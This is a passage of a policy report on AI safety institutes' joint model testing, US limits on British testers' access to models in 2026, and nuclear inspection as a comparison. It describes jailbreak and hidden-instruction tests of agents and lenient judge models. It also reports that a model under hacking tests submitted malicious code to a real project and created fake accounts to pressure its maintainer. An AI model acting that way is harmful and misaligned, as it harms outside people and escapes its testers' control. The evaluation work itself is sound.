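The first exercise was deliberately easy. In October and November 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on public question sets. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes one of these, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, as probably too easy to tell good models apart. That hardly mattered, because the teams wanted to know whether their scores would match.

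The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same test and got different scores. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The Americans measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams then shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's working and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Its error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so about six in ten of the model's apparent mistakes had come from how the test was run.

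If Singapore had tested alone, it would probably have published the lower figure. The comparison worked because the teams had made some of their choices separately. If all three had run the same faulty code, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have looked for the fault.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, three government teams got scores more than nine points apart for the same model because they elicited its answers differently, though none of them made a mistake. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. Singapore's team gave four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining its instructions and got 82.7. A government that wants to know the most a model can do should use the highest figure, but one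 that wants to know how the model serves an ordinary customer might prefer a lower one.

The American team also ran a question set in fourteen languages and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. But the team had supplied its worked examples only in English, which may have contributed to the gap. Members with native speakers could test models better in such languages, and multilingual testing became the subject of the second exercise.

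### Harmful requests in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, and the United States did not take part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages from Cantonese to Telugu. Some prompts sought help with violent or non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and others were jailbreaks, which try to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Singapore's team ran the tests in every language, and people at each participating institute then judged the answers in languages they knew.

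Human judges accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weak point. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did 8 and 14 points worse in English than in their best non-English language.

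The most widely applicable finding was about using models to mark answers. The researchers had a third model mark every answer and compared its verdicts with the human ones. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful help, and the marking model accepted it. In another disagreement, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model explained what the sample needed before it mentioned legal and ethical considerations. The marking model accepted this answer, but the human judge did not. Institutes also use models to mark answers to open-ended questions about biology and chemistry, so the weakness matters beyond this exercise.

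Local knowledge mattered as well as language. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. Neither London nor Washington could easily supply such expertise in ten languages. Developers have noticed the results, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, cites in a brief that covers multilingual jailbreaks. The results are limited, since most languages had few judges, the main results came from a single run, and the exercise measured only how safely the models behaved.

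### Agents, and faults in the tests themselves

The third exercise tested models' actions rather than their answers. In the strand on fraud and data leaks, agents received simulated tools and about 1,500 tasks across nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 156 tasks per language. Some tasks involved harmful requests or hidden malicious instructions, while others were innocent but easy for an agent to carry out carelessly. On average, the larger, closed model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller, open one in about 23%. Both did worse than the models in the earlier chat tests, although the tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison.

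Marking was harder too. Seah and colleagues report that the two judge models disagreed with human annotators on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, usually because the models were too lenient. In one case they treated an instruction to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Disagreements were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An institute that relied on automatic marking, with no native speakers to check it, could not safely conclude much from a difference of a few points between two tested models.

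While analysing the Farsi results, Canada's institute noticed that agents seemed safer in Farsi than in English when a harmless request came with a hidden malicious instruction. The analysts concluded that the agents were worse at using tools in Farsi and so failed to finish the harmful task. They expect safety in Farsi to decline as the models' capabilities improve. An institute that recorded only whether harm occurred would mistake incompetence for caution, and its reassuring result would not hold for the next model.

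The hacking strand is the only joint work that came close to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Its purpose was to find out which settings change a score, and most of them changed little. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead. Raising the temperature did hurt one model, labelled Model E, whose average score on InterCode fell by about 39% between the lowest setting and the highest. (The report's closing advice names the other model, Model F, as the one that suffered, which contradicts its own detailed results.)

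Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes, and both models were already gaining little by the time they reached 1 million. Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently, and AISI's later tests have shown that they do. The lesson that still holds is to try several limits on a comparable model before each test.

Some of the tasks were also faulty. A keyword search of the InterCode records found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. In one task the agents had to download a file that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this error alone caused four failures in ten. The search was crude. Both models faced the same tasks, so the threefold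 difference suggests that it also picked up problems the agents had caused themselves. Even so, the testers concluded that they may have underestimated the models' success rates, which is the more dangerous error in a test of hacking ability. People found these faults by reading the records. Comparing scores between institutes would not have exposed them, because all three were using the same tasks.

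A country did not need a large institute to take part. For the second exercise, Australia drew on CSIRO's Data61 (part of its national science agency), the Gradient Institute, a university institute and two private firms, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Most of the same organisations helped with the third, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A government can assemble a team quickly this way, but the experience may stay with the contractors when the work ends.

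### What the members have agreed in writing

After the San Diego meeting, the Network turned to common practices. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points on which members agreed, such as setting an objective before testing, reporting uncertainty and checking the records for problems. These points are unlikely to be controversial, so the five questions left open are more informative. One was whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are much the same as AISI's threat models. The Network had therefore not settled whether to use what AISI, its coordinator, regards as the first step in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

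The members completed their first guide, the Network's *Best Practice*, in time for the Seoul meeting. It covers automated evaluations of language models, in which software or another model marks the answers, and is meant for outside evaluators using tests that someone else wrote. Its advice is practical within that scope. For instance, to stop testers from tuning their instructions on the questions they later score, it recommends splitting a question set into three parts: a handful of items for experimenting, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, which testers should not look at until tuning is finished. It also recommends small trial runs before a full run, complete records, and checking any judge model against human verdicts. The joint exercises had shown that much of this was needed.

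The list of exclusions is long. The guide does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also leaves out:

- red-teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- tests of agents, except where the general advice happens to apply;
- assessments by experts of whether a model can do specialised professional work;
- tests of propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
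- uplift studies.

A new institute running an evaluation like AISI's test of Mythos Preview could use the guide for instructions, scoring and record-keeping, but it would have to look elsewhere for the threat model, the simulated company network and a way to judge what 22 steps out of 32 means. The guide refers readers to a post by AISI for token budgets for agents. In 2024 the members named the interpretation of tests as a subject for shared guidance, but twenty months later they put it outside the scope of their first guide.

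It makes sense to start small, because new evaluators will probably run automated tests first, and the guide refers readers to other publications on several of the subjects it omits. These include work on agents by METR, an American non-profit, and on uplift studies by the think tank RAND. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. Singapore has meanwhile gone ahead on its own with a guide to testing agents and a scheme to accredit private testing firms, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce*.

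Secrecy is harder to overcome than scope. For the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness about the purpose and method of evaluations, except for sensitive material such as weapons-related and hacking datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. The exception is sensible, but it covers much of what a new institute would need to test for dangerous capabilities. France's institute advised evaluators with little money or access to work out which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. This resembles AISI's own progression of tests, but a small institute may lack the means to go beyond the lightest ones.

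### How far dangerous-capability testing has spread

The Network has spread a common method for routine tests much further than the skill to test for dangerous capabilities. Six members besides Britain have run or varied a joint test since the start of 2025, and several have learned to read agents' records and to distrust automatic marking. An institute needs these skills before it can attempt anything harder. The only dangerous-capability work on the public record is one strand on hacking, in which the AI Office and Australia used existing public tasks. It is hard to tell how much the Network taught them, because no one measured what either team could do beforehand.

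The shared knowledge also comes mostly from two institutes, the British and the American. AISI's Inspect and the American version of Cybench supported the hacking strand, and the July guide builds above all on NIST's draft. NIST said in February that the members' early consensus reflected many of the American institute's efforts. Singapore is the main exception, since it led two of the joint projects and supplied its own software. Shared methods make results easier to compare, but they leave the other members with few independent ways to notice when the British or American method is wrong.

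Cooperation on the more sensitive work seems to happen between pairs of countries. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026 without the Network's other members, and AISI announced a joint statement at the end of June with Germany, which has no seat of its own in the Network. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people from Japan and South Korea attended their institutes' first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, where the Korean side presented its red-teaming of models that handle more than text. Access also seems to be arranged with individual institutes. Microsoft made its British testing agreement with AISI, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* mentions the Network only as a channel through which the company plans to share priorities and methods.

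Two governments that trust each other can exchange secrets that a group of ten cannot. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already share intelligence through the Five Eyes partnership, to which the network's other six members do not belong. The arrangement between Britain and Canada is probably the most likely to pass on the harder skills. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), published on 13 October, commits the two governments to sharing information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models. It also mentions staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would let Canadian engineers learn by working on a real test, but so far the governments have promised only to explore them.

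## What happened in 2026 when Washington decided who could test?

AISI's early access depends on agreements with developers, most of them American. In September 2026, the US government asked two of those developers to hold back their new models. The government had already spent the summer deciding which customers could use the newest models. The White House dealt with the companies privately, so most of the public record comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

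### An export order three days after a launch

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 passes questions on some dangerous subjects to a weaker model, and Mythos 5 has fewer such restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the release of Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the US government, so officials already had some part in deciding who got the less restricted version.

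On 12 June the government issued an export-control order on national security grounds. *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the order forced Anthropic to disable both models for every user. The Commerce Department worried that users could bypass the models' guardrails. Bloomberg reported that the government had barred Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. American customers also lost access to the models, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

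Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and institutions that run or defend critical infrastructure. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks. The administration did not explain how it chose the organisations. On the same day OpenAI gave a new model a limited release, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government later restored access more widely.

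In July, government control over access became routine. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their strongest hacking models, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Even if it was voluntary, Anthropic would probably treat a request as close to an instruction, because the government had already taken two of its products off the market within three days of launch.

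None of this kept AISI away from Mythos 5, which it tested before launch and again in July.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to American testers only

At the start of September Anthropic released the next version in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 for anyone to buy and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites a Financial Times report that AISI did not get the model before its release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Only American organisations received it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

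Early coverage described this as Anthropic's own decision, and Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had declined to submit the model. The White House request, which became public two weeks later, makes Washington's influence a more likely explanation, but nobody has published the date officials first made it. They may have asked Anthropic before the launch, or Anthropic may have followed the summer's practice of clearing its partner lists with Washington. Anthropic's public statement suggests the company wanted to give wider access than it was permitted to.

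The British government avoided a quarrel. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". But Henry de Zoete, AISI's director in September, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model.

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, AISI could in principle have opened an ordinary account and tested Fable 5.1, the public version. It would have learned whether the safeguards worked, but much less about what the model can do without them, because Anthropic had set Fable 5.1's filters broadly enough to block even some harmless requests in biology and cybersecurity.

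AISI missed a model whose risks were a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, describes the strongest hacking abilities of any model the company had released. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held the second judgement "with some uncertainty". It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its makers' intentions, from very low to low. The card's summary names METR, the American non-profit, as an outside tester whose findings supported Anthropic's view that the model poses little risk in automated AI research. AISI has most to contribute on hacking and weapons, but it had no chance to check Anthropic's judgement on either before the release.

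### "Our policy with every new frontier model"

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the president's cybersecurity office (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Politico relied on one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment.

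The senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. The official added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the record, because AISI had tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, and it tested OpenAI's Astra the week it was released, at the start of September. American agencies may have finished their reviews first each time, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

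The reason makes sense for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Whoever has such a model first can repair their own systems before others learn to attack them, and a government will want to protect its own hospitals and power grids first. Each extra group with access to an unreleased model also adds a way for something to go wrong. AISI had supplied an example in July. During its hacking tests, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and says it has since tightened its test environments and monitoring. The officials quoted in the press did not mention the incident, so it may have had nothing to do with the request.

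The American case has two weaknesses. First, testers are a small part of the risk. The model normally stays on the developer's machines during a test, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that developers could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Second, the argument fits restricted models much better than public ones. Fable 5.1 was on general sale while Mythos 5.1 was kept from AISI. Keeping British testers away from the unrestricted version gave American defenders a head start over the British government, but it did nothing to stop a criminal who found a way past Fable 5.1's safeguards. AISI looks for such flaws and reports them to developers, so delaying its work could also leave American users exposed for longer.

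An American review that ends at about the time of release also makes the British test much less useful. AISI can still measure the model after release and warn British ministers, but the developer can no longer fix what AISI finds before the public gets the model.

### Which models missed a British test

Only the Mythos 5.1 case is well established. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats these as the models the White House wanted held back, but neither company confirmed it.

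| Model | Launch (2026) | Did AISI test it before or at launch? | Did AISI test it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, both before launch | Yes, Mythos 5 in July |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September | No | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI's Astra | 3 September | Yes, in launch week | Not publicly known |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not | Not publicly known |
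| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Not publicly known |

The British government does not say which models AISI is testing, so the blanks in the last column are poor evidence of whether AISI has tested a model. It could have tested all of the September releases by now. AISI's 23 October post was about the behaviour of Mythos 5, which it had tested in July.

The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's report that access had returned. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1. By 11 October, about 40 days had passed since the date on its system card, and AISI would normally have started work before the card's date.

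### How the access came back

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to the summary in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied behind the scenes, and AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's inclusion is surprising because Politico's story had mentioned only the other two. If the Telegraph's list is right, the restriction had also applied to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and an American parent company.

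The administration did not explain the change to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times carried. Reuters read it as a sign of a softer line on international safety work, and noted that two days earlier the president's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. Lobbying may have worked, or American agencies may have finished with the September models, since the stated policy was to share them with partners after a review. If Narayan persuaded the White House to drop the policy, AISI should get the next model on the old terms, but if the review had just ended, AISI will face the same wait each time. Either way, the White House has only stopped objecting, and has not required any company to share a model with Britain.

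Ministers did not seek a power to compel access in response. On 12 October Narayan was due to give a speech in London warning that the leading developers must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would require companies running critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches. The government also planned to use frontier models to defend its own departments, and to give businesses more help from the National Cyber Security Centre. These measures would help Britain prepare for attacks by people using AI, even if AISI lost its access again. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had told the United Nations in September that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards, but President Trump wants American developers largely to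 police themselves.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should build up work that depends on it less. They would have it help British testing firms become trusted providers and lead research on harder technical problems, such as verifying what AI agents have done. They see an advantage in AISI not having been created by either AI superpower. That may make it acceptable as a broker between governments, though it did not help in September.

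### CAISSI moves towards the White House

The American institute, which would presumably do some of the initial testing, lost two directors during the same months. One was dismissed in April and the next resigned a few months later, after which the head of NIST took over as acting director.

By August members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems performed. It had released its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI as late as 23 July. NIST still published the institute's draft guide to uplift studies in November, but the guide covers methods and doesn't assess any particular model. ABC News compares the institute to the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, had also asked policymakers for more money and support for the institute.

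Control of the institute was also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. It also reported that Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two former officials, that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

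Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, and it could use both on its small budget. They have a point. A small unit in the Commerce Department can ask a company to wait for its results, but a request from the president's staff is much harder to refuse, as AISI discovered from the other side. The risk is that the institute would gain access and influence while the public learned less from its work, and a bigger budget would not prevent that. The institute could lower the risk by publishing its findings on each model on a fixed schedule, whatever they were, but since the summer it has done the opposite.

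If these reports are right, the National Cyber Director's office asked the companies to keep new models from AISI, and its head also helped manage the American testers who would see them first. He may have had good reasons for both. But outsiders could not tell at the time whether a wait reflected a real security review or a shortage of staff to carry one out, because the administration's testing framework was also unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September.

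### What follows for other countries

The episode shows that a third party can interrupt access that depends on goodwill, even when neither the tester nor the developer has asked for a change. Britain had no dispute with Anthropic. Mythos 5.1 is a less certain example because Anthropic's part in the decision is unclear. The later request is better established because officials from both governments confirmed it, though anonymously.

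The episode does not show that more institutes like AISI would stop one government's decision from shutting out all the independent testers at once. The White House said that the companies are American and American systems come first, which applies just as well to France, Japan or Canada. If ten capable institutes had existed in September, the White House could have made the same request about all of them. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so no other country's institute could have filled in for AISI. The June order is an even clearer case because, by Bloomberg's account, it covered every foreign national.

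More institutes might have given the excluded governments more bargaining power. If the Telegraph is right, lobbying by a single minister was enough, and several governments asking together might have succeeded sooner. But Britain is a close intelligence ally with an institute that American companies find useful, and a country without those advantages might have waited much longer. Washington could also have readmitted only the countries it favoured. Britain negotiated alone, so there is no evidence from 2026 about how a group would have fared.

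Any institute could have kept testing open-weight models whatever Washington did, although these were months behind the models that AISI could not see. The EU's legal right to demand access would have given some protection against a request like September's, at least for models on sale in Europe. It would have helped little in June, when the export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market everywhere, including Europe.

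## What does the staffing of nuclear inspections show about depending on a few states?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, began work in 1957 and has about 180 member states. Its Department of Safeguards is a shared technical inspectorate that checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards, and states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept them on all their nuclear material. Each state declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements, samples, and readings from the cameras and seals that the Agency leaves behind.

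In 2023 the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff from 95 countries, who covered 190 states and 1,367 facilities and other locations. They had €162 million from the regular budget and another €28 million in extra contributions. That is about €1 million per state, and the total is roughly two and a half times AISI's yearly £66 million. Most of the 848 are analysts, technicians and support staff. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the number of inspectors as 350. If that is right, the department's 14,302 days in the field in 2023 average about 41 per inspector.

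The totals for 2024 were slightly higher, with over 3,150 on-site checks, and the IAEA reached a conclusion about 175 states. More inspectors would not have helped it reach conclusions about most of the others. In mid-2025, 13 states with little nuclear material still had an old form of agreement that suspends the IAEA's right to inspect them, so it draws no conclusion about them.

### The money is more concentrated than the staff

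The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists the nationality of all 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025. It covers the whole Agency, including its work on power, medicine and safety, so it is only a rough guide to the safeguards department. The table also shows which of the ten countries with the most nationals on the staff analyse the Agency's samples, run a safeguards support programme, or pay for junior staff.

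| Country | Professional staff | Share | Laboratory that analyses samples | Safeguards support programme | Pays for junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 8.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | 69 | 6.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Austria | 62 | 5.5% | No | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 5.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | 44 | 3.9% | No | No | Yes |
| Russia | 44 | 3.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
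| China | 39 | 3.4% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India | 37 | 3.3% | No | No | No |
| Canada | 29 | 2.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Germany | 29 | 2.6% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These ten countries supply 45% of the professionals, and 108 member states have at least one. Kenya has 17, as many as South Korea. The six deputy directors general came from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States. No nationality comes close to dominating the Agency, and this is partly deliberate. Under its statute, competence comes first in hiring, but the Agency should also recruit from as many countries as possible.

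The United States and China together owe about 45% of the annual budget, roughly $250 million, but supply 12% of the professionals. Both have increasingly paid late, according to Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the director general, warned in June 2026 that the Agency could not meet its legal obligations without large payments soon.

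In June 2025, 199 of the Agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The Agency said budget constraints had delayed some of the hiring. Each vacancy drew an average of 142 applicants, but specialist posts in safeguards may be harder to fill than that average suggests, since the safeguards department has started a scheme to attract more candidates for junior technical jobs.

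The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in 2005 that the Agency faced a staffing crisis because so many inspectors and safeguards managers would retire within five years. The inspectorate survived, but retirements are still a concern. Thirty professionals in the safeguards department reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, and almost a third of the Agency's professionals will leave within seven years because of age or expiring contracts.

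### Where inspectors learn the work

New IAEA inspectors take a six-month introductory course. Eleven people finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven had started. Much of the practical teaching happens outside Vienna, because trainees need real nuclear material and working plants. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, says it has trained every IAEA inspector since 1980 to measure uranium and plutonium from the radiation they give off. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) records 34 courses outside headquarters in a year, mainly at member states' nuclear facilities, and says these courses depend heavily on the plants and people those states provide.

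AI evaluators can train more easily than nuclear inspectors, because any team can practise on an open-weight model without asking its owner, while inspectors have to be let into an enrichment plant to learn how to inspect one.

The equipment also comes largely from a minority of members. Twenty-three states and the European Commission run support programmes, which were working on 281 tasks in mid-2025. An American programme supplied a system that measures cylinders of uranium gas without an inspector present, Germany's delivered software for a handheld radiation detector, and Australia's wrote image-recognition code for a robot that checks spent fuel. Some governments also lend the Agency specialists, known as "cost-free experts", and pay their salaries. Sixteen states have agreements to fund junior professionals, and they paid for 57 in the two years to June 2025.

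Borrowed staff can have divided loyalties. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that looked for chemical, biological and missile programmes in Iraq in the 1990s, took most of its inspectors on loan from governments. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. When the Security Council replaced the commission later that year, it required the new inspectors to be UN employees.

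The IAEA's own record in Iraq is more reassuring. In March 2003, two weeks before the American-led invasion, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had used those claims to argue for war. It was also the Agency's largest funder and trained its inspectors. The Agency still contradicted it, probably because the inspectors worked for the Agency and reported to a board of many states.

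### Laboratories that analyse single particles

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had worked on a nuclear bomb at undeclared sites, in some cases close to buildings they had been visiting. The Agency then adopted environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles escape from almost any plant that handles the materials. Laboratories can tell how far uranium has been enriched from a particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The Agency collected 600 such samples in 2023.

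For years only a handful of national laboratories, mostly in states with nuclear weapons, could measure single particles precisely. The Agency had a laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, but its older instrument poorly measured the rare isotopes uranium-234 and uranium-236, which help to show where uranium came from and whether it has been in a reactor. The Agency therefore relied for its most sensitive evidence on governments that often had a strong view of the country under suspicion. ElBaradei argued that this cast doubt on the independence of the whole system.

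In 2011 the Agency installed its own large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, a more powerful machine than it had before. The instrument fires a beam of ions at a particle to knock atoms loose, then sorts them by mass precisely enough to distinguish a uranium isotope from molecules that weigh almost the same. The Agency can now check an outside laboratory's result, or do without that laboratory if a government withdraws it.

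The Agency still uses the other laboratories. Its network has 26 qualified laboratories at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including Russia and China as well as the United States, Britain and France. The Agency regularly sends them comparison samples to test the laboratories' accuracy, much as the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes compared their scores on school maths problems.

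A finding can also be easier to believe when several countries help to produce it. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which blamed contaminated second-hand equipment from abroad. Pakistan, the source of the equipment, later sent parts for comparison. The Washington Post reported in August 2005 that scientists from the United States, France, Japan, Britain and Russia had traced the weapons-grade particles to the Pakistani parts. Because the conclusion supported Iran's explanation and American scientists had helped to reach it, neither Tehran nor Washington could easily dismiss it as the other side's work.

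### How a state can refuse an inspector

The standard agreement for states without nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, gives each state a say in who inspects it. The director general proposes an inspector and sends the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If it accepts, the person becomes a "designated" inspector for that country. The state can still object later, and the Agency must then propose somebody else. The state does not have to show that the inspector did anything wrong.

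A state that keeps refusing inspectors, to the point of impeding inspections, can be referred to the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, makes refusal slightly harder by treating three months of silence as acceptance. Governments wanted the right to refuse inspectors because inspectors see commercially and militarily sensitive equipment. That right also lets a government remove the inspectors who know its programme best without formally breaking the agreement.

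In September 2023, after the United States, Britain, France and Germany criticised Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, reportedly French and German. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said this had removed about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, who had rare knowledge of enrichment. He accepted that Iran's safeguards agreement formally allowed the withdrawal but condemned it as disproportionate.

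Experience matters in this work because some violations are easy to miss. A new inspector can check a seal or weigh a cylinder, but may not recognise that a few pipes are in the wrong place. In January 2023 inspectors at Fordow, an enrichment plant built inside a mountain, noticed that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges differently from what it had declared. Samples then contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the 90% usually regarded as weapons grade.

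In June 2024 the Board asked Iran to reverse the decision, without success. In May 2025 the IAEA (2025) listed the loss of experienced inspectors and the cleaning of suspect sites among the obstacles to verifying that Iran's programme was peaceful. Outsiders cannot know how much the Agency missed as a result. It kept visiting the declared plants and measuring their output, and it could still estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when war broke out in June 2025.

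### What Iran's later refusals cost

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, 2025). Iran then passed a law restricting its cooperation with the Agency. In September the Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on resuming inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but they had not seen the bombed ones or the enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

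That partial recovery ended when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 and the Agency stopped its field work again. An interim peace accord between the United States and Iran in June did not quickly bring inspectors back. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) quoted Grossi insisting that the accord required inspections, two days after an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them.

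*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, a working power station that the strikes had not damaged. By then the Agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for about a year and a half, although inspectors should normally check such material every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan shortly before the first strikes. Inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

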